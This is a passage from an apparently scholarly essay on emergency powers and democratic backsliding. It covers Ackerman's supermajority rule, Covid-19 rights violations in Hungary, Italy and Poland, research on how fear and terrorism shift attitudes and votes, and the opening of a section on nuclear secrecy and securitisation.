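| Every two months after that | 80% | 21 |

The thresholds rise over time because a scare usually fades. Just after an attack, almost everyone votes yes, so a high threshold would make little difference. As the alarm fades, opponents become more willing to vote no, and a governing party seldom holds 70% or 80% of the seats. A president who wants to keep the powers must therefore win opposition votes, which is a reason to use them moderately from the start.

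The votes on the PATRIOT Act show how this might work. In October 2001 the House passed it by 357 votes to 66, or 84%, which would have cleared even the highest threshold. In December 2005 the House voted by 251 to 174, or 59%, to make most of the temporary sections permanent. That would have fallen just short of Ackerman's second threshold. But the PATRIOT Act was ordinary legislation, and Ackerman's rule would cover only a declared emergency. A government that expects to lose a renewal vote can try to get the same powers through an ordinary law, which needs only a simple majority.

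South Africa's experience suggests that governments can avoid constitutional checks on emergency rule by using ordinary law. Its constitution requires 60% of the National Assembly to approve any extension of a state of emergency after the first. When Covid-19 arrived, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, and a minister kept renewing it for two years without needing such a vote.

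The constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe attacks the idea in *The anti-emergency Constitution*. He objects to any gap in the constitution during which those in power may take steps to save the nation. Ackerman would presumably reply that such gaps open anyway, and that planning for them is safer.

The proposal has a more serious difficulty with threats to human survival. Ackerman designed it for terrorism, assuming that even an attack like September 11 does not endanger the existence of the state. The emergency is meant to reassure the public, so little is lost if a fifth of the legislature ends it too early. If the danger could kill everyone, ending the emergency too early might be a catastrophic mistake. On the other hand, Ackerman's rule would push legislators to deal with a long-lasting danger through ordinary law rather than a prolonged emergency.

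### What governments did in 2020 and 2021

Edgell and colleagues based their standard for what a democracy may do in an epidemic on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that lets states suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens "the life of the nation". Such measures must be necessary, temporary and free of discrimination, and states may never suspend certain rights, such as freedom from torture. So a lockdown or school closure did not count as a violation unless it was indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or enforced with abuse. Postponing an election did not count either.

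The researchers looked for seven kinds of violation: discrimination, breaches of rights that no state may suspend, violent enforcement, measures without a time limit, sidelining the legislature, official disinformation about the virus, and restrictions on the media. They gave each country up to 20 points, depending on how severe its violations were, and divided the total by 20 to get an index from 0 to 1.

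Kolvani and colleagues later extended the data to June 2021. Their figures for each country's worst score over the fifteen months break down as follows:

| Worst score, March 2020 to June 2021 | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| No violations (0) | 12 | 1 |
| Minor (0.05 to 0.15) | 22 | 8 |
| Moderate (0.20 to 0.30) | 21 | 36 |
| Major (0.35 or more) | 14 | 30 |
| Total | 69 | 75 |

Half the democracies reached a moderate or major level of violations at some point, compared with 88% of the autocracies. The moderate level covers a wide range of scores. Among the liberal democracies at that level, the United States, Belgium and Slovenia reached 0.20, or four points out of 20, while Ghana reached 0.40.

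Media restrictions were by far the most common violation, with major limits in 98 of the 144 countries by June 2021. This figure probably exaggerates what the pandemic changed. The coders could not always separate new restrictions from old ones, so they considered the general state of press freedom, and a dictatorship with decades of newspaper censorship could score badly without doing anything new. Violations that hid information or helped governments escape scrutiny were generally more common than physical abuse. In the 2020 data, 39 governments spread disinformation and 29 severely undermined the legislature, while the researchers found widespread violent enforcement in six countries.

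The violations became less common as the pandemic went on. The average score fell from 0.24 in the spring of 2020 to 0.18 a year later, the number of countries with major violations fell from 37 to 19, and the number with none doubled from 17 to 34. This decline came while the virus was still spreading, which shows that crisis powers don't always keep growing during a crisis. But the average score was still three-quarters of its earlier level, so most of the violations that began in the first months were continuing when the data ended.

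In the first months of the pandemic, Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz (2020) forecast a high risk of democratic decline in 48 countries. *An Update on Pandemic Backsliding* (Edgell, Grahn et al., 2020), which used a different index, listed only seven by the end of June that year: El Salvador, Hungary, India, the Philippines, Serbia, Sri Lanka and Uganda. All seven had weak institutions before the virus arrived. The update also found that two-thirds of democracies had committed no violations or only minor ones. The share in the table is lower, at half, but the table covers a longer period and includes disinformation.

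### Whether the violations saved lives

Leaders who broke these standards usually said they were protecting the public. Edgell and colleagues tested this claim by comparing the index with reported Covid-19 deaths per million people in 138 countries, adjusting for age, life expectancy, health spending, the earlier level of democracy and deaths in the previous quarter. They found no relationship. By their main estimate, a country whose score was 0.2 higher would have had about 7% fewer reported deaths, but the margin of error ranges from roughly 26% fewer to 17% more.

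Some kinds of violation did correlate with deaths. Countries with violent enforcement tended to have more deaths, perhaps because beatings made people less willing to comply, or because police resorted to force where compliance was already poor. Countries that restricted the media tended to report fewer deaths, and the researchers suspect that controlling the press made it easier for governments to hide them. They repeated the test with excess mortality (deaths above the normal level for the time of year), which is harder to conceal. The overall index still showed no significant relationship, though only 63 countries had the figures and none were in sub-Saharan Africa.

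The index covers abuses committed alongside ordinary lockdowns, such as gagging journalists or governing without a time limit, but not the lockdowns themselves. The result therefore doesn't show that restrictions were useless, only that there is no sign the abuses helped. The margin of error is too wide to rule out some benefit, and the researchers call their findings suggestive. Still, countries that kept to democratic standards did not fare detectably worse, at least in this emergency, which counts against the common claim that a government must choose between those standards and survival.

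### Declarations and notices to the United Nations

Governments also became less inclined to declare emergencies. International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022) counts as many as 93 in force in March 2020, but an average of 51 after 1 July of that year, even though later waves of infection were much larger. Strong democracies and outright dictatorships declared emergencies less often than the countries in between. International IDEA suggests that dictators don't need a declaration to restrict rights, while strong democracies can often manage with their normal powers and some cooperation between parties.

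The fall from 93 to 51 may partly reflect a change of legal method rather than restraint. Some countries, including Germany and Czechia, wrote new laws for the pandemic. When a power moves from an emergency decree into a statute, it drops out of the count but remains in force. This can be an improvement, since a parliament has debated the statute, but it can also make a temporary power permanent.

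A state that suspends rights under the Covenant, which lawyers call derogation, is supposed to notify the United Nations, naming the rights and giving an end date. Most states never filed a notice during the pandemic. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* followed 139 countries week by week and found that filing was generally associated with better conduct. Among states at high risk of democratic decline, those that filed had a nearly 100% chance of avoiding discriminatory policies, against about 50% for those that didn't. They were also more likely to put a time limit on their measures, but slightly more likely to impose major restrictions on media freedom.

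The derogation study does not show that notifying the UN restrained governments, because those that did so probably cared more about their reputation to begin with. It also measures democratic decline with a V-Dem index that combines a country's pandemic violations with the earlier weakness of its institutions, so its finding that declining states violated more rights follows partly from how the index is built. The study classes Hungary as low risk, although Hungary scored 0.339 in V-Dem's June 2020 update, above the 0.3 cut-off for high risk.

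### Hungary, Italy and Poland

Hungary's use of emergency powers drew more criticism than any other in Europe. On 30 March 2020 its parliament allowed Viktor Orbán's government to rule by decree with no end date. The government made publishing false information about the pandemic punishable by up to five years in prison and stopped local health officials from speaking to the media. It never notified the UN that it was suspending any rights.

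Hungary's decree powers ended that June, sooner than many critics had expected. But Edgell and colleagues note that a new law then let the government declare future emergencies without parliament's approval. This made the powers easier to regain, a lasting change that anyone who checked only whether the emergency had ended would have missed.

Ackerman's rule would have helped in Hungary only if it had stayed in force. In parliament, 137 of the 199 members, or 69%, voted for the decree powers. That share would have met the rule's thresholds for the first four months but fallen short of the 70% required after that. But the same bloc was also large enough to amend the constitution, so it could have abolished the rule before the vote.

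Comparing Italy and Poland is a more careful way to test whether written rules decide the outcome. Poland had much better protection on paper. In *Democratic backsliding and resilience in extraordinary times*, Cassani, Panaro and colleagues (2023) chose the two countries because the results were the opposite of what their constitutions would suggest.

Italy's constitution does not provide for a state of emergency. The government declared one at the end of January 2020 under an ordinary civil protection law, which did not permit it to restrict basic freedoms. In late February, with the virus spreading fast, it issued a vague decree that let the prime minister take "any appropriate restrictive measure" by administrative order, without a vote in parliament or the president's signature. The prime minister used this power, which would have been easy to abuse, to lock down whole regions and then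 the country.

Yet from late March Italy's government narrowed its powers and involved parliament again. Between May and December 2020 it presented its Covid-19 measures to parliament 60 times, compared with 13 appearances in the whole of 2019. Italy changed governments during the emergency, in early 2021, and the new prime minister, Mario Draghi, used the administrative orders less and gradually lifted the restrictions.

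Poland's constitution, by contrast, has a detailed procedure for natural disasters, which a 2002 law says include epidemics. The government can declare a state of natural disaster for 30 days and can extend it only with the lower house's consent. Nobody may change the election law during the emergency, and no national election may take place until 90 days after it ends. These sensible rules are meant to stop a government from exploiting a crisis at the polls.

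Poland's ruling Law and Justice party avoided these protections by never declaring a state of natural disaster. Instead, it created a new "state of epidemic" that had none of them. A presidential election was due on 10 May 2020, and the party's candidate, President Andrzej Duda, was the favourite. Crises tend to help incumbents at first, and during a lockdown Duda was practically the only candidate who could travel. In April the party pushed a bill through the lower house in a single day to hold the whole election by post and put a government ministry in charge of it. The Senate held the bill up, the preparations fell behind, and the May vote never happened. Duda narrowly won the rescheduled election that summer, with 51% in the second round.

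The ban on elections during an emergency gave the government a strong reason not to declare one. Any strict safeguard may have the same effect if a looser procedure is available. Drafters would do better to attach the protections to the measures rather than to the declaration, so that a government that closes the country down has to accept the time limits and the election rules, whatever it calls the situation.

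Cassani and colleagues attribute the difference between Poland and Italy to the strength of their democratic institutions before the pandemic and their governments' commitment to democracy. Law and Justice had been taking control of Poland's courts and state media since 2015, so it faced weaker checks. They conclude that the pandemic sped up a decline that was already under way. This fits the pattern Dagan and Benvenisty found in the countries they studied, but two cases can't separate the effect of institutions from that of a government's intentions. Italy's government never tried to abuse its powers, and Cassani and colleagues admit they can't show that an attempt would have failed.

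### How often democracies recover

*How democracies prevail* (2021) uses V-Dem's electoral democracy scores from 1900 to 2019 to measure separately how well democracies avoid serious decline and how well they avoid breakdown once a decline has begun.

A democracy is unlikely to begin a serious decline in any given year. This happened in only 96 of the 4,374 country-years in which it could have, or about 2%. At that rate, though, about half of all democracies would begin a serious decline within 31 years. The danger has also grown, since 59 of the 96 episodes started after 1992.

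Democracies are much worse at recovering from erosion. Of the 84 episodes that had ended by 2019, only 19, or 23%, stopped short of breakdown. This is the source of the claim that about one democracy in five survives erosion once it has begun. But a decline counts as an episode only if it totals at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A country that loses 0.05 and then recovers isn't counted, so the figure leaves out many of the easiest recoveries. It would be more accurate to say that a democracy that has already declined considerably usually breaks down.

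Countries with strong courts and long experience of democracy were more likely both to avoid democratic decline and to stop it once it had started. Richer democracies were also more likely to avoid decline, but were no better at stopping it. These findings favour acting early. They also make the months after an emergency more important than they seem, because a government that has weakened the courts has damaged one of the few things associated with recovery.

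Democracy has deteriorated worldwide since the pandemic, but it was already deteriorating before. Nord and colleagues find that the average country's democracy score peaked in 2012 and had fallen by 10% by 2025. When countries are weighted by population, the decline began in 2003. In 2005, 12 countries were becoming more autocratic, about a quarter of the number in 2025. These figures can't show how much, if anything, Covid-19 added to the decline. Because the trend began years before the virus, it is weak evidence that the pandemic harmed democracy. Media censorship is the most common tactic among governments that are becoming more autocratic today, and it was also the most common violation during the pandemic, but many of these governments were censoring the press long before 2020.

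Italy behaved well during the pandemic, but Nord and colleagues list it among the countries that newly qualified as autocratizing in 2025, so a country that behaves well in one emergency may not do so in the next. Poland is no longer on the list. Its Law and Justice government tried to manipulate an election in 2020, but voters removed it in 2023, so the damage was reversible. Of the 18 countries now becoming more democratic, 10 are reversing a recent decline.

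### Surviving and learning the wrong lesson

The political theorist David Runciman thinks that surviving crises can make democracies complacent. His 2013 book *The Confidence Trap* follows established democracies through seven crises between 1918 and 2008. They usually looked slow and quarrelsome beside their autocratic rivals, but they usually came through because they could change policies and leaders when something wasn't working. With each recovery, they grew more confident that they would always recover. They put off difficult reforms until the next emergency and became less able to tell a passing crisis from one they couldn't muddle through.

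Runciman chose mostly rich, long-standing democracies, the kind most likely to survive, so his book is less informative about places like Lesotho or Hungary. He argues that democracies do well by making mistakes and correcting them, but nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone. If he is right, established democracies facing a danger to human survival are more likely to respond too weakly until it is too late than to panic and become dictatorships.

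Covid-19 is only a partial guide to how democracies would handle an existential threat. Its first weeks were similar in some ways, when nobody knew how deadly the virus was, governments relied heavily on experts, and many people were afraid of dying. But the seven million deaths reported to the World Health Organization by 2023 amount to less than one person in a thousand. Officials published figures every day, so critics could check a government's claims against hospital admissions and compare them with other countries. Vaccines arrived within a year and gave people a reason to expect the emergency to end. Lockdowns also burdened nearly everyone, which gave nearly everyone a reason to want them lifted. Secret surveillance of a few laboratories, justified by the risk of an engineered plague that does not yet exist, would not create the same pressure.

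Some checks would probably work better than others in an unprecedented emergency. To decide whether a measure is necessary and proportionate, a judge has to estimate how large the danger is, and may have little choice but to accept the government's estimate. Journalists would have the same problem. Expiry dates, fixed election days and Ackerman's 80% vote don't depend on anyone's estimate of the danger, but they could also interrupt measures against a real threat.

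## Fear, strong leaders and extremist votes

Expiry dates and fixed election days return decisions to legislators and voters, but they offer little protection if frightened voters want a leader who will ignore such limits. Fear could plausibly make people want such a leader, because those who can't deal with a danger alone may look for someone who seems able to, and may care less about privacy or free speech when their lives are at stake. Fear could also make people cling to their own group and turn against outsiders, which would help parties that blame foreigners or minorities.

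Not all of these reactions threaten democracy. Someone can support a curfew during an epidemic and still want an election as soon as it ends. Researchers often group the reactions as a "conservative shift", so a finding that fear makes people more conservative may be about immigration or defence and have little to do with democratic institutions.

### Who changes under threat

An *authoritarian predisposition* is a lasting preference for obedience and uniformity over autonomy and difference. Researchers usually measure it by asking what children should be like, for example whether a child should above all be obedient or independent. These questions avoid politics, and people's answers change little from year to year.

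Feldman and Stenner (1997), in *Perceived Threat and Authoritarianism*, argue that threat activates this predisposition. In their theory, the most important threat is the breakdown of a shared order, which later work calls *normative threat*. It can come from leaders who have lost people's trust or from deep disagreement in society. People who value uniformity respond by demanding more of it, while people who value difference stay as they are or become more tolerant, so their attitudes diverge.

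By contrast, Hetherington and Suhay (2011), in *Authoritarianism, Threat, and Americans’ Support for the War on Terror*, found in two national surveys that Americans who scored high on authoritarianism did not become more hawkish after September 11. One explanation is that such people see the world as dangerous even in quiet times, so an attack changes little for them. People who score low normally feel safe, and when an attack frightens them, they start to support measures that authoritarians already wanted, which makes the two groups more alike.

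If Feldman and Stenner are right, a scare mobilises people who were already open to authoritarian politics, and everyone else can still try to outvote them. It seems worse if Hetherington and Suhay are right, because then a scare weakens support for civil liberties among the people who would normally defend them.

Stevens and Banducci (2022), in *What Are You Afraid of?*, argue that both sides are right, but about different threats. On 22 May 2017, during a British election campaign, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The British Election Study was interviewing about a thousand people a day at the time, so Stevens and Banducci could compare people interviewed before the attack with those interviewed after it. The share who named terrorism, security or a related fear about immigration as the country's most important issue rose from 12% to 33%.

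That answer counted as a sign that a person felt physically threatened. The measure of normative threat was how far people placed themselves from the two main parties and their leaders on a left-right scale. The table shows how preferences differed between people who felt little of a threat and people who felt a lot. Each preference is scored from 0 to 1, and a positive number means a more conservative answer.

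| Preference | Terrorist threat, low authoritarianism | Terrorist threat, high authoritarianism | Normative threat, low authoritarianism | Normative threat, high authoritarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places self on the right | +0.05 | +0.01 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Feels British more than European | +0.10 | +0.01 | −0.05 | +0.13 |
| Puts immigration control first | +0.18 | +0.10 | −0.03 | +0.07 |
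| Wants to keep nuclear submarines | +0.09 | −0.01 | −0.12 | +0.05 |

Fear of terrorism was associated with more conservative views mainly among people low in authoritarianism, as Hetherington and Suhay would expect. Normative threat widened the gap between people low and high in authoritarianism, as Feldman and Stenner would expect. The bombing's estimated overall effect was much smaller than the numbers in the table, because the bombing raised each kind of threat in only some people. National identity, for instance, changed by about two points out of 100 among the least authoritarian people and by less than one point among the most authoritarian.

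These comparisons are weakened by the fact that people chose which issue to name, so those who named terrorism may already have held more conservative views. The main questions also covered topics such as public housing, the environment and Theresa May's merits as prime minister, but not whether people would give up elections or let a leader ignore the courts. The study is therefore better evidence about whose views change than about whether those people would accept less democracy.

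In Stevens and Banducci's account of normative threat, political unity calms authoritarians and political quarrels alarm them. After September 11, Republicans and Democrats sang together on the steps of the Capitol. After the Manchester attack, the opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn connected it with British foreign policy and cuts to police funding. If they are right, the open criticism that checks a government in an emergency may also make some citizens want firmer leadership. Stevens and Banducci suggest that this alarm may last longer than the fear of another bomb.

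### Reminders of death

According to *terror management theory*, the underlying cause is the knowledge that we will die. People control this anxiety by attaching themselves to a culture or nation that will outlive them. Reminding them of death should therefore make them more loyal to their own worldview, harsher towards its critics and perhaps fonder of leaders who stand for it. Since the thought of death should be enough to cause these effects, even without an enemy or attack, the theory would seem to apply directly to warnings about human extinction.

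In the usual experiment, some participants write about their own death and others write about something else, such as watching television or having toothache. Everyone then rates two essays, one praising their country and one criticising it. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022) note in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* that researchers have reported the effect in several hundred experiments, and that a 2010 review put its average size at 0.82 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person in the death group would prefer the patriotic essay more strongly than about 79% of the comparison group.

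The largest attempt to repeat one of these experiments failed. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019) repeated a well-known 1994 study with more than 2,200 participants at 21 laboratories across the United States. They wanted to find out whether expert help makes a replication more likely to succeed, so about half the laboratories followed a procedure developed with several of the original researchers, and the rest designed their own from the published article. Neither group found the effect, which left the question about expert help unanswered.

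*Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, by Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, reports a final pooled estimate of 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.17. An effect of that size would put the typical person in the death group ahead of only about 53% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect.

Three defenders of the theory, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, objected that the replicators had departed from their own plan, which called for at least 40 participants in each condition. When the three counted only the laboratories that met this target, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen and colleagues then ran the analysis with 45 combinations of rules about whom to include. Some of these kept only white, American-born participants who identified strongly with the United States, the group in which the original researchers most expected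 an effect. Most of the analyses favoured no effect.

Many Labs 4 tested whether a few minutes of thinking about their own death made Americans prefer a pro-American essay writer to an anti-American one. It did not test support for strong leaders or emergency powers, and its participants were not in danger. The labs also collected their data at an unusual time, from September 2016 to May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election. One of the original researchers had said beforehand that they would not run the study then. In a later account of the project, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff accept that the effect might appear only in certain political climates or during catastrophes. But a theory about a basic human fear is much less useful if nobody can specify in advance when it applies.

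Sætrevik and Sjåstad came closer to testing attitudes to democracy. They gave 101 Norwegian students the usual patriotic essays and also a pair about security after a terrorist attack, one favouring open debate and prevention and the other favouring censorship and surveillance. They expected a reminder of death to increase support for the democratic essay, since rights and openness are part of the mainstream Norwegian worldview. The theory therefore predicts that fear of death makes committed democrats more committed, not that it makes everyone authoritarian. The reminder had no detectable effect on either pair of essays, and a second experiment with 784 Americans found none on patriotism. The first sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

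The theory still has some support. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 people in 22 laboratories and found that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind. But the theory's political claims also depend on what people do with those thoughts. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, reviewed at least 643 studies and found that different methods of correcting for unpublished failures gave conflicting answers. They warned against drawing firm conclusions from any single method. Replication Index's *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses* attributes much of the conflict to a coding error and estimates the average effect at between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations once the error is fixed. Any effect in ordinary conditions is probably small.

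### After terrorist attacks

Real attacks frighten people more than a writing exercise does, and there is far more research on how they change political opinions. Godefroidt's 2022 review, *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes*, combined 1,733 estimates from 326 studies, which covered more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries. Terrorism correlated with hostility to outsiders (r = 0.126), political conservatism (r = 0.131) and rally effects such as trust in leaders and attachment to the nation (r = 0.090).

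These correlations are small, since 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If half of a group of 200 people were exposed to terrorism and half of the 200 held conservative views, a correlation of 0.131 would mean that about 57 of the 100 exposed people held such views, compared with 43 of the others. That difference could decide a close election, but it is far smaller than a whole population abandoning its principles. Godefroidt doubts that terrorism puts democracy at risk through public opinion.

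Even this may overstate the effect of attacks. The correlations were larger in studies that surveyed people only once, which can't show whether fear of terrorism makes people hostile to Muslims or people already hostile to Muslims fear terrorism more. Studies from the United States and Israel also found larger effects, as did studies of Islamist violence. There is hardly any research on other kinds of terrorism or on countries outside the West.

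Godefroidt finds that much of the rally effect comes from the surge of support for President George W. Bush after September 11. *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust* (Naegel, Nivette and Czymara, 2024) found that the evidence for a rally in Europe came largely from unusual cases, such as the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Leaders therefore can't count on a rally. After the Manchester bombing, respondents became slightly less likely to call Theresa May the best prime minister, and she lost her majority at the election seventeen days later.

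Earlier research finds that rallies in public support last roughly three to six months, and they also help leaders who don't want to weaken democracy. But a rally can have lasting results if the government acts during it. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act while Bush's approval was near its peak, and most of the act's temporary sections stayed in force after his approval fell. So even if a study finds that public opinion is back to normal after a year, the scare may still have done lasting harm.

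### What people wanted during Covid-19

Covid-19 frightened people in many countries at once. Some researchers had been asking people about democracy before the pandemic, so they had a baseline, which studies of sudden attacks often lack.

Foa and Welzel (2023), in *Existential insecurity and deference to authority*, compared surveys in eight Western democracies from before and during the pandemic. They describe Covid-19 as an existential risk, meaning a risk to people's own survival, not humanity's. In the year before the pandemic, 26.1% of respondents approved of having "a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". Approval rose to 32.7% in the pandemic's first year and was 32.8% in its second. Support for letting experts make decisions instead of the government rose from 52.0% to 59.5% and then slipped to 58.4%.

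This is some of the most direct evidence that a frightening event can make people want less democracy, because the question explicitly mentions parliament and elections. The rise also lasted longer than a normal rally. But in Germany, Britain and Sweden, support for a strong leader fell at the start of the pandemic, while support for expert rule rose. Foa and Welzel weight their average by population, so the United States counts most, and Americans also went through mass protests and a bitter presidential election in 2020. After they adjusted for the economy, political instability and other influences, the pandemic was associated with a rise of 5.5 to 7.4 points in support for a strong leader. The statistical evidence for this was weaker than for the rise of 8.6 to 10.5 points in support for expert rule.

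One test of whether fear was responsible used a weekly British poll that ran from November 2019 into early 2021 and asked people how satisfied they were with the way democracy worked and how they had felt that week. Satisfaction rose from close to a record low before the pandemic to well above its long-run average by April 2020. It fell over the summer as deaths declined, then rose again with the winter wave. During the waves, people who had felt scared or stressed tended to be more satisfied than others, but between waves this link disappeared or reversed.

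The British poll ties the change to fear more closely than a year-to-year comparison could. But the rise was in satisfaction with existing democratic institutions, which doesn't suggest that people wanted to get rid of them. Part of the early rise may also have been unrelated to the virus, since the poll began during the Brexit deadlock, when satisfaction had plenty of room to recover. The poll does show that this kind of deference can follow the danger closely, rising and falling within months.

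The best evidence on longer-lasting effects comes from Spain. Amat, Arenas and colleagues (2025), in *Pandemics meet democracy*, surveyed Spaniards eight times between January 2020 and January 2024, returning to many of the same people. The first survey took place just before the virus spread widely in Europe, and the second shortly after the government ordered everyone to stay at home.

From the second survey onward, they also ran an experiment, asking each person whether a threat justified drastic measures even if these limited individual liberty, and whether people needed to unite around strong leadership to meet it. They randomly chose whether the questions named the coronavirus, climate change or international terrorism. In March 2020, agreement with drastic measures was extremely high for the coronavirus, more than two points higher on the answer scale than for either other threat.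 Willingness to limit freedom was also unusually high for climate change and terrorism that month, as if fear of the virus had spread to other subjects.

Support for restrictions against climate change and terrorism dropped quickly after the first lockdown, while support for restrictions against the virus declined more gradually. By January 2024, people were less willing to limit freedom or unite behind a strong leader against the coronavirus than against the other two threats. Amat and colleagues conclude that Spaniards had only adjusted to the circumstances, and had not changed their minds about the value of liberty. They can't show that opinion returned exactly to its level before the lockdown, because their experiment started after the lockdown did. Their question about "strong leadership" is also milder than the one Foa and Welzel used, since a strong leader can still face parliament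 and elections.

Faith in experts followed a different course. Amat and colleagues asked whether experts should decide policy instead of politicians, whether politicians should treat problems as technical matters, and whether a party's competence matters more than its ideas. Agreement rose by about 10%, or a quarter of a standard deviation, between January and March 2020, and was still significantly higher than before the pandemic nearly four years later. The share of people who ranked competence as a politician's most important quality rose by about 7 percentage points, while the share who ranked honesty first fell by about 10.

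The shift came mostly from people who had previously been less keen on experts, which suggests that they learned something from the pandemic. Amat and colleagues don't regard it as a turn against democracy, and wanting competent ministers is not undemocratic. But saying that experts should decide "and not politicians" comes close to guardianship. The falling value people place on honesty is also worrying, because voters can't easily correct a competent official who lies about a danger.

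Surveys that measure support for strong leaders and experts on a single scale can hide this difference. PsyPost's *Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures with conservatives most affected* describes research on 84,677 people in 59 countries. Those who felt more threatened were more supportive of authoritarian government, a category that covered rule by a strongman, the army or experts. The British, German and Swedish figures show that a frightened public can move towards one of these and away from another. Much of the apparent support for strongmen may therefore come from people who want leaders with expertise.

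### From attitudes to votes

People who tell an interviewer that a strong leader would be a good thing may not vote for one, because a vote, unlike a survey answer, has consequences, and voters also care about taxes, party loyalty and the leader's competence. Foa and Welzel found more approval for strong leaders during the pandemic, but they also cite research showing that populist parties lost support. They connect the defeats of Donald Trump in the United States, Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and Andrej Babiš in the Czech Republic with those leaders' early attempts to play down the virus. Fear of the disease seems to have hurt leaders who told people not to be afraid, though other factors also influenced all three elections.

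Economic crises have more clearly helped extremists. *Going to Extremes* (2016), by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, covers more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30% on average, which would take a party from 10% of the vote to 13%. The far left made no comparable gain. Parliaments became more fragmented and governments' majorities shrank. These effects were strongest in the first five years and had mostly faded after ten.

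The three economists did not find the same pattern after ordinary recessions or after severe economic shocks without a financial crisis. Neither hardship alone nor fear of it seems to explain the result, since people also worry about their jobs in a normal recession. The economists suggest that voters blame a banking crisis on a reckless and favoured elite, and resent paying to rescue it, which sounds more like anger than fear. Godefroidt describes a similar division in research on terrorism, where anger is linked to far-right voting and support for military retaliation, and fear to support for more cautious measures such as ethnic profiling or deporting immigrants.

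A financial crisis also fits Feldman and Stenner's idea of normative threat quite well, because it makes established leaders look unworthy of trust. But Funke, Schularick and Trebesch used election results and had no record of what voters in 1931 felt. Most of the crises also did not end in dictatorship. An extremist party whose vote rises from 10% to 13% can enter a coalition in one country and remain in opposition in another. Because extremist politics is distinct from authoritarian politics, a larger far-right vote is a warning sign for democracy but does not measure its decline.

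The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 is the closest case to a deadly threat followed by a dictatorship. Kristian Blickle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found in *Pandemics Change Cities* (2020) that German cities where influenza had killed a larger share of the population gave more votes to the extreme right, above all the Nazis, in 1932 and 1933. The relationship remained after he allowed for unemployment, wages, city spending, population losses in the war and earlier right-wing voting. It was stronger in regions with a history of blaming Jews for medieval plagues, and he found no such relationship for the Communist vote.

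More than a decade passed between the deaths and those elections, and Germany went through hyperinflation and the Depression in between. The Nazis won less than 3% of the national vote as late as 1928, which is odd if frightened people already wanted an authoritarian leader in 1919. Blickle suggests that the pandemic changed society in the long term. He finds that the worst-hit cities later spent less per head, especially on services for the young, and he also considers resentment of foreigners. Either could matter for years after the fear of influenza had gone.

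City averages also can't show whether the people who lost relatives voted for the Nazis or whether their neighbours did. Bad housing or poor health might have led to both more influenza deaths and more discontent in some cities, in ways that the available statistics miss. The 1932 elections are better evidence than the March 1933 election, which took place after Hitler had suspended basic rights and while his followers were attacking opponents. Influenza struck almost every country, and very few of them became dictatorships of this kind, so at most it made a bad situation in Germany worse.

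None of these voting studies measures fear, and the surveys that do rarely track how the same people vote. It is therefore plausible that frightened citizens elect strongmen, and there is some evidence about both fear and voting, but very little that links the two.

### Danger to oneself and danger to everyone

Almost all of this evidence concerns dangers that people could see around them. The Spaniards in March 2020 were shut in their homes while hospitals filled up. In Britain, people who lived closer to Manchester or London became more likely than others to name terrorism as the main issue only after the attacks. A warning that some technology may kill everyone within a few decades brings no lockdown or casualties, so it would probably change political attitudes less.

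British deference faded in the summer of 2020, although everyone knew the virus still existed and might come back. Merely knowing about a danger was apparently not enough to sustain deference. In Many Labs 4, too, thinking abstractly about their own certain but distant death had almost no effect on people's preferences. A speculative threat to the whole species seems unlikely to affect them more.

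That comparison is limited, partly because participants in the experiments were asked only about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, people cope with death by attaching themselves to something that will survive them, such as a nation, but extinction would destroy the nation too. The theory therefore leaves it unclear whether the prospect of extinction would make people defend their worldview more fiercely or find it useless as a comfort.

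Under the other theories, a distant danger can affect people's politics without causing much physical fear. A long public argument over whether humanity is about to destroy itself, with experts contradicting one another and governments apparently unable to respond, is a good example of normative threat. According to Feldman and Stenner's theory, it should lead citizens with an authoritarian predisposition to demand more order, without making other citizens less tolerant. None of these studies tested that prediction with a threat of extinction, and it is a weaker claim than that fear of extinction will drive whole populations towards dictators.

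The lasting preference for experts may be more relevant, because the public has to rely on experts for warnings about extinction. But Spaniards could watch experts during Covid-19 and judge them by what happened. Specialists in human extinction have no such record, so the public may not trust them as much.

All of this changes if a danger to everyone becomes immediate and personal, as it would in the first days of an engineered pandemic or a nuclear crisis. People would then be in much the same position as Spaniards in March 2020, but more frightened. They would probably be very willing to give up rights, and someone might exploit that willingness before it faded.

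## Nuclear weapons, secrecy and the power of one person

Democracies have lived with nuclear weapons for more than eighty years, longer than with any other man-made threat to civilisation. The weapons led to large changes in American government. Officials and legislators made most of these changes, with little pressure from frightened voters, and made some of them in secret.

### Who has to be convinced

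Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a *speaker*, usually someone with authority, presents a *claimed threat* to the survival of something valuable, such as a state. An *audience* has to accept the claim before the speaker can take an *extraordinary measure* that breaks the usual rules. Without that acceptance, the speaker has made only a "securitising move". The theory does not address whether the threat is real.

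In 1945 and 1946, many atomic scientists warned that another war could end civilisation and that only international control of the bomb would prevent one. Generals and conservative politicians spoke mainly of their own country's survival and warned that the Soviet Union would get hold of the bomb's secrets. Congress was the audience that mattered. While it was working on an atomic energy bill in February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had sought atomic information. Congress chose the extraordinary measure of secrecy, and the scientists' plan for international control failed at the United Nations.

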